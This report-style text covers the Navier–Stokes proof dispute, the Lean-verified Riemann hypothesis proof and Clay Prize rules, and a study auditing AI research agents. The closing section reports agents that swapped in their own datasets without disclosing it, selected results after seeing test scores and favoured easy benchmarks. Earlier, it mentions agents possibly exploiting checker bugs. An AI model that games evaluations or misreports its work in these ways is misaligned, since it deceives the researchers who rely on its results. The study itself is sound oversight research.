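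The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. The open question was whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or can develop a singularity, in which the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time.

OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, that a singularity can form. About 10,000 AI agents, working at once, found the proof 88 hours after the effort began. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send each other messages. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution, but OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

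### What each side had proved

The equations are short:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f any external force. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, whose solutions are easier to make break down because they lack viscosity, which tends to smooth out the motion.

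When an outside force is allowed, anyone can produce a singularity by writing down a flow whose speed becomes infinite, putting it into the first equation and calling whatever is left over the force. But that force will normally become infinite too. The hard part is finding a flow whose growing terms cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth. OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches long and thin as it speeds up.

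The official problem has four versions. Proving A or B requires showing that flows with no outside force always stay smooth. Proving C or D requires finding only one flow that breaks down under a smooth force, and OpenAI proved both C and D. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the force was part of the official problem and not a workaround that OpenAI invented. But the popular version of the question is whether a fluid can break down without an outside force, and *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett) calls the force a controversial loophole.

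The mathematicians in the dispute, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had solved a different problem:

| Singularity in | Viscosity | Outside force | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler equations, forced | None | Smooth | Buckmaster and Alpöge |
| Euler equations, unforced | None | None | OpenAI |
| Navier–Stokes equations, forced | Yes | Smooth | OpenAI |

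### The dispute in order

Both forced results build on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years constructing singularities with outside forces, although their forces were not smooth. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge took up this approach with help from LLMs about a year before the announcement, and made slow progress until 15 August, when they obtained their Euler result. They used Anthropic's models and Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into Codex throughout the project.

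On 1 September, OpenAI heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. The company says it later realised that the rumours concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge. OpenAI set its agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later confirmed that the company had been curious whether its own model could do what Anthropic's model was rumoured to have done.

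The agents solved the unforced Euler problem first, using nearly 100 agents for about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The agents had a proof by 5 September, and the Lean check finished the next day. OpenAI contacted the pair, believing that the pair had solved Navier–Stokes too, and only then learned that the pair's result was for Euler.

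In calls on 6 September, Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the Codex sessions or given it access to them. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes his account that OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training. Late on 7 September, he and Alpöge released their work, and Buckmaster published a statement about the calls. He wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data, and added, "I am not accusing anyone of anything."

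OpenAI said in its announcement the next day that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it was released, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. The company thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the company told the *New York Times* on 9 September that it was "impossible" for anything Buckmaster had entered into Codex in the previous two months to have affected the system, through training or otherwise.

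The two statements are compatible because the later one covers a shorter period. The two months before 9 September include the breakthrough of 15 August, so the later statement, if it is right, rules out the most valuable drafts as a source. It does not cover the earlier months of the project, when the pair had no Euler proof but had already chosen the approach that led to one. It also refers only to Buckmaster's prompts, not to any Alpöge may have entered. OpenAI may have good evidence for saying "impossible", but in the sentence the newspaper published, the company does not explain how it checked.

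### The offer of credit

Buckmaster and Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher who led the talks, also disagree about who would have received credit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck's first message to Alpöge promised that "all the academic accolades for this historic result" would go to the pair. Altman says OpenAI offered to let them publish first, to suggest that they receive the prize, and to make Buckmaster the lead author of a rewritten Navier–Stokes proof.

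Buckmaster says Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship. Bubeck replies that he never asked to remove Alpöge from the pair's own work. He did say things would be simpler if Alpöge were not an Anthropic employee, because he thought it inappropriate for someone at a rival company to be an author of OpenAI's proof. Both accounts describe an offer of authorship on the Navier–Stokes paper to Buckmaster alone. OpenAI had an understandable reason to keep a competitor's employee away from its internal model. But the offer, which Buckmaster turned down, would have split up a partnership whose work OpenAI said it wanted to honour.

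When Buckmaster said he would go public, Bubeck asked why he would ruin his career. Buckmaster took this as a threat. Bubeck says he was responding to a threat to take unfounded accusations to the press, but he has apologised for the words and says he withdrew them during the call.

They also disagree about how much people contributed. Bubeck's message said the model had needed "very little human input", which Buckmaster says was untrue. OpenAI's announcement says employees chose the problems, moved agents towards the most promising one, and used Codex to pass the best ideas from one group to another. Bubeck adds that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so they could not have contributed much to the mathematics. Both descriptions could be accurate, since the team resembles the leader in Tao's imaginary olympiad squad, who solves nothing but decides which ideas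 the students should pursue.

The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper names OpenAI as its author but acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced it together. Buckmaster gives much of the credit to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and has said Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal.

### Correct, but independent?

The Lean check settles whether the proof is correct, but not whether the agents came up with its ideas independently. Lean would have accepted the same file if they had copied every idea from somebody's draft.

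OpenAI's best public evidence of independence is its Euler result. A singularity with no outside force is harder to find than one with a smooth force, so the agents could not simply have copied it from the pair's forced proof. OpenAI also says the proofs differ significantly. This is good evidence that the system could do original work on such problems, though it does not show where the idea for the Navier–Stokes force came from.

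Buckmaster was alarmed to hear that OpenAI's proof used a force. He knew of almost nobody else trying that approach, and he doubted that a model would find it within days from the problem statement alone. But versions C and D of the problem both mention a force, and OpenAI says it gave all four versions to different groups of agents. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work was also public, and OpenAI's paper places its construction in the same line of research. Two teams that start from the same papers may well choose the same method, so the resemblance is only weak evidence that one learned from the other.

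Even by OpenAI's account, the effort was not independent of the rumours. Knowing that a rival may have solved a problem makes it easier to justify spending heavily on it, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost of the solution in the millions of dollars. But learning that someone has solved a problem is very different from learning how they did it. Buckmaster says that information about the pair's work had reached OpenAI before it sent the first prompt, but the public does not know whether that included anything about their method.

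### What could settle it

Several kinds of evidence could help:

| Evidence | What it could show | What the two sides provided in September |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data records | Whether the pair's sessions went into any model the agents used | OpenAI's two statements |
| Access logs | Whether an employee or an agent opened the sessions | OpenAI's denial |
| Dated drafts | Which ideas the pair had, and when | Finished papers, Lean proofs and Buckmaster's account of the dates |
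| Agents' prompts and messages | How the agents came to use a smooth force | A summary, and an offer to show the pair all the prompts |
| Outside audit | Whether OpenAI's records support its statements | No audit report |
| Rerun with an earlier data cutoff | Whether the system could find the proof without the pair's data | No rerun |

Training-data records would be the most direct evidence. They would need to cover earlier models too, if the new one was trained on their output. De-identifying the data would not solve the problem, because a draft without its authors' names still contains their mathematics.

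The pair could narrow the question by publishing Buckmaster's account type and settings, which would show whether OpenAI's rules allowed it to train on the drafts, but not whether it did. Popular AI explains that OpenAI may train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out, but excludes business accounts by default. Live Science reports that it was unclear which kind Buckmaster had.

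The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, and these might show which group first tried a smooth force, and why. They would be much less useful for ruling out an influence from training. An agent that suggested the idea unprompted could have written the same message whether it invented the idea, read it in a published paper or learned it from a draft.

OpenAI's Noam Brown said that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model had run on high-security computers without live web access. Access logs could confirm this. An auditor could inspect them privately, since OpenAI could hardly publish other customers' conversations or the details of how it trains its models. The Next Web said that releasing the agents' logs would help settle the matter, and noted that no independent process had tested either side's account of the private talks.

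A rerun would be expensive. OpenAI would first have to train a comparable model without the pair's data. The agents produced 300 billion output tokens (fragments of text) across all the problems, which Willison estimated would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million. If the new model found the proof, that would show the drafts weren't necessary, though the original system might still have used them. If it failed, bad luck or different decisions by the people directing the agents might be the reason.

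Shaw (2026), in *Tristan Buckmaster closes OpenAI loophole in Navier–stokes Equations proof*, reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge said in November that they had closed the loophole with a new AI-aided write-up. That strengthens their claim to a share of the credit for the whole problem, but it is not evidence about what influenced OpenAI's system in September.

### What the Fields medallists asked for

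Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) reproduces the full text. The signatories argue that solving famous problems is only a means to understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating those problems as a benchmark. They object to companies rushing to announce solutions without taking time to write them up properly or cite earlier work, and say this raises "severe attribution and plagiarism questions".

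The declaration does not mention OpenAI or Navier–Stokes. Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* connects it to the proof. This is reasonable because Tao wrote that the declaration grew out of the signatories' discussions over the previous week, and linked to an article in *The Economist* about mathematicians' anger at OpenAI's methods.

The medallists asked mathematicians, AI companies and society to address these issues urgently. They did not propose a rule, or ask OpenAI to release its logs or submit to an audit. More than 7,000 people had signed the letter by 18 September, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). In the same piece, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that ideas of mathematical understanding have always changed, and that people can work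 together to interpret an AI's proof as they already do with very long human proofs. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers declined to sign. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics*, agrees with the criticism of AI companies but notes that the medallists rushed out their own letter while complaining about rushed announcements. Pachter also thinks mathematicians themselves have often failed to nurture students and ideas.

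The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), published in June and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, was an earlier and more specific appeal. According to a University of Edinburgh summary, it asks commercial users of AI to meet the standards expected of academic research. Those standards would require OpenAI to cite Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, which it did. They are harder to apply to unpublished drafts, because a researcher usually knows when they have borrowed from a colleague's draft, but a company may not know what its model learned from a customer's draft.

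## The Riemann hypothesis and the Millennium Prize: a checked proof that people do not yet understand

Levent Alpöge, one of the two mathematicians in the Navier–Stokes dispute, announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, widely considered the most important open problem in mathematics. He published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code with a four-page note, but no paper explaining the argument. A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, confirmed that the proof was correct. Nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain it from beginning to end.

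The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, now has a proof that is almost certainly right but that hardly anyone can follow. It has to decide what a winning solution needs besides being correct.

### What the hypothesis says

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, have no divisors except 1 and themselves. They follow no obvious pattern, but a standard formula estimates how many there are up to a given size. It gives about 78,628 below one million, and the true count is 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis limits how wrong the estimate can be. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the hypothesis is true, the error is at most about 550 at one million and about 26,000 at one billion, below which there are about 50.8 million primes.

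Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function, which begins as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at the negative even numbers and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all those other points have a real part of 1/2.

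The real part matters because each of these zeros adds an error to the estimate of the number of primes up to x, and the error from a zero with real part b grows roughly like x to the power b. If x is a trillion and b is 1/2, that power is one million. A single zero with real part 3/4 would make it one billion.

Alpöge also proved the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe more specific groups of primes, such as those ending in 7. Mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, as Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, and those results now hold without that assumption.

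### Who contributed what

Alpöge says he had found two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and that he guided Claude to the matching situation for ordinary whole numbers. He says Claude far outpaced him from there and did most of the work near the end.

The argument adapts Stepanov's method, which proves a similar hypothesis for certain curves by using polynomials that equal zero many times at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repetition. According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea: to imitate the repetition with a very long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another.

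Alpöge published a timeline, compiled by Claude, of the work from 6 October to 16 November. He warned that he was partly paraphrasing Claude's summaries of mathematics he had not mastered. He also credited OpenAI's mathematicians because he had recognised a related idea in one of their results.

Alpöge deserves credit for admitting how much he did not do, and people rarely understate their own part in solving a famous problem. But he works for Anthropic, which benefits if people believe that Claude did the hardest part, and Maier notes that Alpöge made the announcement a day after the company's stock-market debut. Alpöge says the cynical explanation of the timing is false and that he alone decided to stop waiting. Outsiders cannot tell from the Lean code which steps were his.

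### What a proof checker guarantees

Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A textbook might prove that the sum of two even numbers is even by writing them as 2m and 2n and noting that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). In Lean, the author must also define "even" and cite the rule that allows the last step. That rule has its own proof from earlier rules, and so on back to a few axioms, which Lean accepts without proof.

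A small program called the kernel checks each of these steps. It applies the same rules to every proof, whether a person or an AI wrote it, so a mathematician does not have to read the code to know that the theorem follows. Reading all 17 million lines at one line per second, without sleeping, would take more than six months.

The number of failed attempts matters a lot for an olympiad score, but it doesn't affect whether a checked proof is valid. Claude could discard a million wrong proofs of the Riemann hypothesis before one passed the check, and that one would still be valid.

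Even when the kernel accepts a proof, people still have to check what the formal statement means, which axioms the proof uses and whether the checking software works.

### Does the formal statement mean what it should?

Lean checks a proof against the statement its users wrote, which may not be the one they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to judging such proofs, gives Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. A careless author might state it for all "natural numbers", which include zero in Lean. The statement would then be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would make a proof impossible, but others can make a theorem much easier to prove.

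Sometimes the Lean code proves a different theorem from the one in the paper. OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Xena found that around 38 of those code files did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, while its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a judge who read only "checked in Lean" would have been misled.

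The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case to judge because Mathlib already contained a definition of it, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined before anyone had a proof. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

Other problems will be harder to check this way. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, that needs more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. If one of those definitions were subtly wrong, a valid proof could establish the wrong theorem.

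Mathematicians who use a verified result also have to notice how far it extends. Christopher Hooley showed in 1967 that a conjecture of Emil Artin's about prime numbers follows from a generalised Riemann hypothesis. That version concerns a different family of functions, which Alpöge's November theorems do not cover, though he expects to prove such extensions.

### Which axioms, and which checker?

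A Lean author can add new axioms, or write the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof. Someone could assume the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and "prove" it in one line. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, so this trick is easy to catch. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge's five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

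The checker itself could contain a bug that makes a false proof look valid. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a spike in 2026 in newly found bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers, partly because AI models had become good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen an agent do so unless somebody asked it to.

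Mathematicians guard against this by running several checkers written by different people. They also used two new checkers, con-leche and con-ron, which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory is consistent. The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof, so malicious code in Alpöge's files could not have interfered with them.

Agreement among these checkers is much stronger evidence than agreement among AI-text detectors, because the checkers apply exact rules, their developers wrote them separately, and two have been proved sound. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT who ran many of the checks, told Scientific American that the chance of anything "fishy" was "approximately zero".

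This is the best example so far of judging work by its output alone. Nobody had to trust Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude, and a complete log of their conversations would have added almost nothing to the evidence that the theorem is true. The method would not work for most other research, because a computer cannot check whether a survey asked the right people or a laboratory contaminated its samples.

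### Is a verified proof enough?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be intelligible to people and give them insight. They point out that proofs have a special status because a mathematician can, in principle, check one without trusting anyone else, but only if they can follow it. An intelligible proof also contains ideas that others can discuss, teach and use on new problems.

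This describes what the Riemann proof lacks. Someone who runs the checkers at home can confirm that the hypothesis is true without taking Alpöge's word for it, but does not learn why it is true. A graduate student would have to work out the proof's main ideas before using it to attack a related problem.

Human understanding has not always been a reliable check on a proof. In 1998, Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. After several years, the referees were still only 99% certain it was right. Hales and many colleagues then produced a formal proof, which took about 20 person-years of work and removed the remaining doubt. More recently, OpenAI retracted three of its 722 papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had come with Lean code.

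De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians already rely on results from outside their expertise. A number theorist may use a theorem from geometry without reading its proof. But somebody understands the geometry and can explain it, whereas nobody could yet do this for the whole Riemann proof.

A theorem can also be useful without an explanation. In 1976, Gary Miller devised a fast test for primes that was guaranteed to be correct only if the generalised Riemann hypothesis was true. With a later improvement by Eric Bach, the test needs at most about 106,000 calculations for a 100-digit number. A programmer can now rely on Miller's test without knowing anything about theta lifts, though this changes little in practice because other good tests exist.

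"Empty triumph" is therefore too harsh. A verified proof justifies believing and using the theorem, and it settles a question that mathematicians had worked on for more than 160 years, but it does not teach them most of what they hoped to learn by answering it.

### Turning the code into an explanation

An unreadable proof can still help people reach a readable one. Alpöge decided not to publish a draft in ordinary language, written with Claude, that ran to more than 250,000 pages. But on 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of the Lean proof only about 76,000 lines long. Rubinstein confirmed that it proved the same five theorems and that six kernels accepted it.

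The new version is less than 0.5% as long as the original, though short code can still be hard to follow. Sernau's group also posted a version of about 300,000 lines that they intended to be more readable.

Rubinstein has been writing a guide for mathematicians who know classical number theory. The 265-page draft of 22 November shows how the Riemann hypothesis would follow from one central inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen statements, none of which it proves outright. The Lean code covers these gaps, so they do not cast doubt on the theorem, but they show how much people still have to work out.

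Interest in the proof is high. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that the audience for Thorne's talk at Cambridge barely fit in the lecture theatre.

The certificate for the Riemann hypothesis came before people studied the proof, which reverses the usual order, and that study has only begun. When Claude found a smaller result about the zeta function earlier in the year, Anthropic had Alpöge and another mathematician, Ralph Furman, study the argument while a colleague worked with Claude on a Lean version.

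A finished explanation will not show that its authors understand the proof, since AI can help write explanations too. Rubinstein openly used Claude, Codex and Gemini for the guide.

### What the Clay Institute's rules require

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), which its board adopted in 2018, sets several conditions for a prize. The table compares them with the position on 4 December 2026:

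| Condition | The Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Publication in a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute, or another outlet the institute accepts | Lean files and a short note on Alpöge's website |
| At least two years since that publication | The two years have not started unless the institute accepts the website |
| General acceptance by mathematicians around the world | Wide acceptance that the theorem is true, but little understanding of the argument |
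| A complete answer to the official problem | The formal statement matches the hypothesis |
| Examination by a committee of at least three people, including two experts | Possible only after the earlier conditions |

The institute can relax its rules on where a solution must be published if experts advise that a published solution is probably correct. It has been flexible in this way before. Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that Grigori Perelman put a proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and that the institute awarded the prize in 2010. The Lean checks would give experts unusually strong grounds for similar advice about the Riemann proof.

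Even then, the earliest date would be November 2028. If the institute instead waits for a refereed paper and one appears in December 2027, the earliest date would be December 2029.

General acceptance is the hardest condition to interpret. The institute may consider how many articles, books and conferences discuss a solution, and which awards it has won. These signs were sensible when mathematicians had to study a proof before accepting it. Now they can accept a theorem within a day and then spend years studying its proof, so the institute has to decide which kind of acceptance counts.

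In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute called Alpöge's announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" and said the journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. It acknowledged that it had written the prize rules when formal verification was much less developed, but said that their principles, which concern correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", still held.

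The rules require rigorous examination and general acceptance, and they give the institute sole authority to decide what both terms mean. They don't list understanding as a condition, but the institute's reading that they require it is reasonable, since it created the prizes partly to encourage deeper human understanding of mathematics. The institute would be fairer to future solvers if it said how it will judge whether people understand a proof. For example, it could require that several experts unconnected to the solver can each explain the complete argument.

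### Who could receive the prize?

The institute has not said who would receive the $1 million. 부산일보's *AI가 푼 리만 가설, 상금 13억 원 누가 받나* (2026) cites a BBC report that the question is troubling the organisers. The rules do not mention AI. They allow a prize for one person or for several solvers, so Claude could not win, but they do not exclude a person who used it.

Under the rules, the institute must also consider whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published insights. It can mention those insights in the citation or recommend including their author in the award. Perelman declined the prize, objecting that it should also have gone to Richard Hamilton, whose work he considered important to the proof, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026).

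The rules make no similar provision for people who explain a proof after it appears. Several teams wrote detailed accounts of Perelman's argument, and the institute did not include them in the prize. That was easy to defend because Perelman understood the proof better than they did. If someone other than the solver is the first to fully understand the Riemann proof, that person will have supplied something the institute now describes as required.

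The institute does not accept solutions sent directly to it or consider supplementary material from the author, so Alpöge could not strengthen a case for credit by sending it the records of his work with Claude. The institute may still investigate further after its committee has reported. It keeps its deliberations confidential and gives no reasons to people whose solutions it assesses, so the public may never learn how it weighed Claude's contribution.

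If the institute cannot settle who deserves the credit, it may award no prize, even for a solution whose correctness nobody disputes.

### How other science prizes assign credit

The Nobel science prizes also go to people, and at most three can share each one. The committees invite selected scientists to make nominations, and candidates cannot nominate themselves. Anyone can nominate somebody else for a Breakthrough Prize, and there is no limit on the number of winners. In 2025, the Breakthrough Prize in Fundamental Physics went to more than 13,000 researchers from four experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The Fields Medal goes to two to four mathematicians every four years, all of them under 40 at the start of that year.

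These committees rely mainly on published work and the private opinions of experts. That worked well when a paper's authors had almost certainly done the thinking in it. The Fields Medal committee may have the most trouble, because the medal also recognises promise. If an AI supplied the decisive idea of a proof, the proof is weaker evidence of what its human author will do next.

Two of the 2024 Nobel prizes involved AI. John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won the physics prize for early work on artificial neural networks. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared half of the chemistry prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. All four had developed AI methods, so their awards are little evidence of how a committee would treat a discovery that someone made by using an AI from another company or from their own employer.

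The AlphaFold award is still a useful comparison for the argument about understanding. In 2020, AlphaFold succeeded in a blind contest to predict protein shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Nobody could fully explain how its network arrived at each prediction, but the prize committee did not treat that as an obstacle. Chemists mainly wanted accurate shapes, and they could compare the predictions with measurements. A mathematical proof, however, has traditionally had to provide an explanation too.

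The limit of three winners also left out most of the people involved. The main AlphaFold paper, published in 2021, had 34 authors. A prize can recognise an achievement accurately but name only a few of the people who produced it.

Judges at school science fairs have long had to ask whether students did the work themselves, because a parent or a professional laboratory may have helped. Fairs commonly encourage students to keep a dated notebook. At the Regeneron International Science and Engineering Fair, judges interview the finalists about their projects, and as in hiring, the interview is harder to fake than the written record.

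The Clay Institute's rules do not provide for such an interview. Alpöge plans to write the proof up properly and give talks about it. His answers to questions at those talks will show how much of the proof he understands by then, but not how much he understood in November, when he and Claude finished it.

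## Auditing AI research agents: the paper alone against logs and code

Software cannot check most research step by step, the way it checked the Riemann proof. If a machine-learning paper reports that a new method gets 82% of answers right, how meaningful that figure is depends on which data the researchers used, how many methods they tried and what they left out. Readers have usually had to trust authors about this. But when an AI agent does the research, software can record every command and result, so a judge could in principle check the record.

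In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for faults in the work of two research agents, then tested how well an AI auditor could find such faults with and without the agents' logs and code. Shah is the integrity chair who later defended ICML's hidden phrases.

### Two agents and an invented puzzle

Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 are open-source systems that use LLMs to take a research task from an idea to a finished paper. Agent Laboratory reviews the literature, makes a plan, prepares data, runs experiments and writes a report. People can give it feedback at any stage, but it can also run without them. The AI Scientist v2 explores a tree of possible experiments and pursues the most promising branches. One of its papers passed peer review at an ICLR workshop in 2025.

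LLMs are trained on much of the internet, so an agent that does well on a familiar dataset may be recalling the answers. Luo and colleagues therefore invented a task. Each example is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule determines which rows are accepted. For instance, it might accept only rows with exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. The agent must write a program that learns the rule from labelled examples. Because the researchers made the data themselves, they knew how hard each dataset was and roughly how well an honest method could do.

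Machine-learning researchers usually train a program on one part of their data, use a second part (the validation data) to choose between versions, and save a third (the test data) for one final measurement. Several of the faults that Luo and colleagues looked for involve misusing the test data.

### Four kinds of fault

The first fault was choosing favourable benchmarks, the standard datasets on which researchers compare methods. Each agent had to choose four datasets from a list of 20 in random order, with coded names and the best previous score on each. A high previous score suggested that a dataset was easy. The AI Scientist v2 seems to have used this hint, as it picked from the easiest of five difficulty levels 47% of the time when it saw the scores and 18% of the time when it didn't. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy datasets. In 82% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice,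 it took the first four on the list. This is a poor way to choose, but it doesn't favour easy datasets because the order was random.

The second fault was data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into a program's training. Luo and colleagues made 20% or 30% of the test labels wrong, so even a program that knew the rule perfectly would score only 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the agent had looked at the test answers. The researchers found no sign of this in 20 runs of each system, but the agents sometimes replaced the data. In five of its runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the dataset or made up its own, and in four of those it reported accuracy above 97%. Its papers sometimes didn't mention the change.

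One of Agent Laboratory's runs produced a paper with even fewer visible signs of a problem. The agent reported scores of 69% on the validation data and 66% on the test data, which look like the results of a decent method that fell slightly short of the best honest score of 70%. But the agent had created an artificial dataset, and in its log it gave faster training or prototyping as the reason. The paper did not disclose this. A referee could read the paper closely without finding the problem, because it was internally consistent, but someone with the code could see which data the program used.

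The third fault was metric misuse, or reporting whichever measure of success looks best. The agents had two equally reasonable accuracy scores, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many colours. The researchers corrupted the test labels so that one score came out lower. When the instructions listed the shape score first, Agent Laboratory reported only that score in all 20 runs, including the ten where it was lower. When the colour score came first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither score in 16 of its 40 runs, using other measures instead. Luo and colleagues concluded that the agents chose arbitrarily, and found no evidence of deliberate misuse.

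The fourth fault was selecting results after seeing the test scores. Suppose an agent tests 20 methods on 1,000 examples each, and every method has a true accuracy of 70%. Luck will typically move each score by about 1.4 points, and if the methods' errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will average about 72.7%. An agent that reports only that method is reporting an improvement that does not exist. This selection is worse than choosing among many drafts of an olympiad proof, because the chosen draft can still be correct.

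Both agents use a built-in scoring step to decide which experiments to pursue or report. To see whether test scores influenced it, Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments whose training, validation and test results all put them in the same order. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. Each system made 200 choices with the original scores and 200 with the reversed ones:

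| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed scores | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1% | 10% | 0% | 49% |

If the scoring step had not used the test data, reversing the scores would have made no difference. An agent can have good reason to avoid an experiment with excellent validation results and a terrible test score, because it might have a bug. But that does not explain why The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst experiment almost half the time.

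### What the auditor found

For the audit, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects for each fault, half with the fault and half without. The agents had produced few or no examples of data leakage and metric misuse, so the researchers added these faults to existing projects. The auditor, Google's LLM Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to say whether each project had a particular fault. In the first condition, it got the task description, the paper and a list of warning signs for that fault. In the second, it also got the agent's logs and code.

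| Fault | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | Faultless projects wrongly flagged with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Selection after seeing test scores | 53.5% | 70% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74% | 30% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so the auditor learned almost nothing from the papers. The referees in Bichler and Gopal's trial had similar trouble.

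Luo and colleagues also report the auditor's F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged projects that have the fault) and recall (the share of faulty projects that the auditor flags). Given 100 faulty and 100 faultless projects, the auditor with logs and code would catch about 78 of the faulty ones and wrongly flag 30 of the others. Its precision is 78/108 = 0.72 and its recall is 0.78. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, which comes to 0.75. With the paper alone, F1 was 0.48. Accuracy is a better guide to this real improvement, because an auditor that flagged every project in this sample would get an F1 of 0.67.

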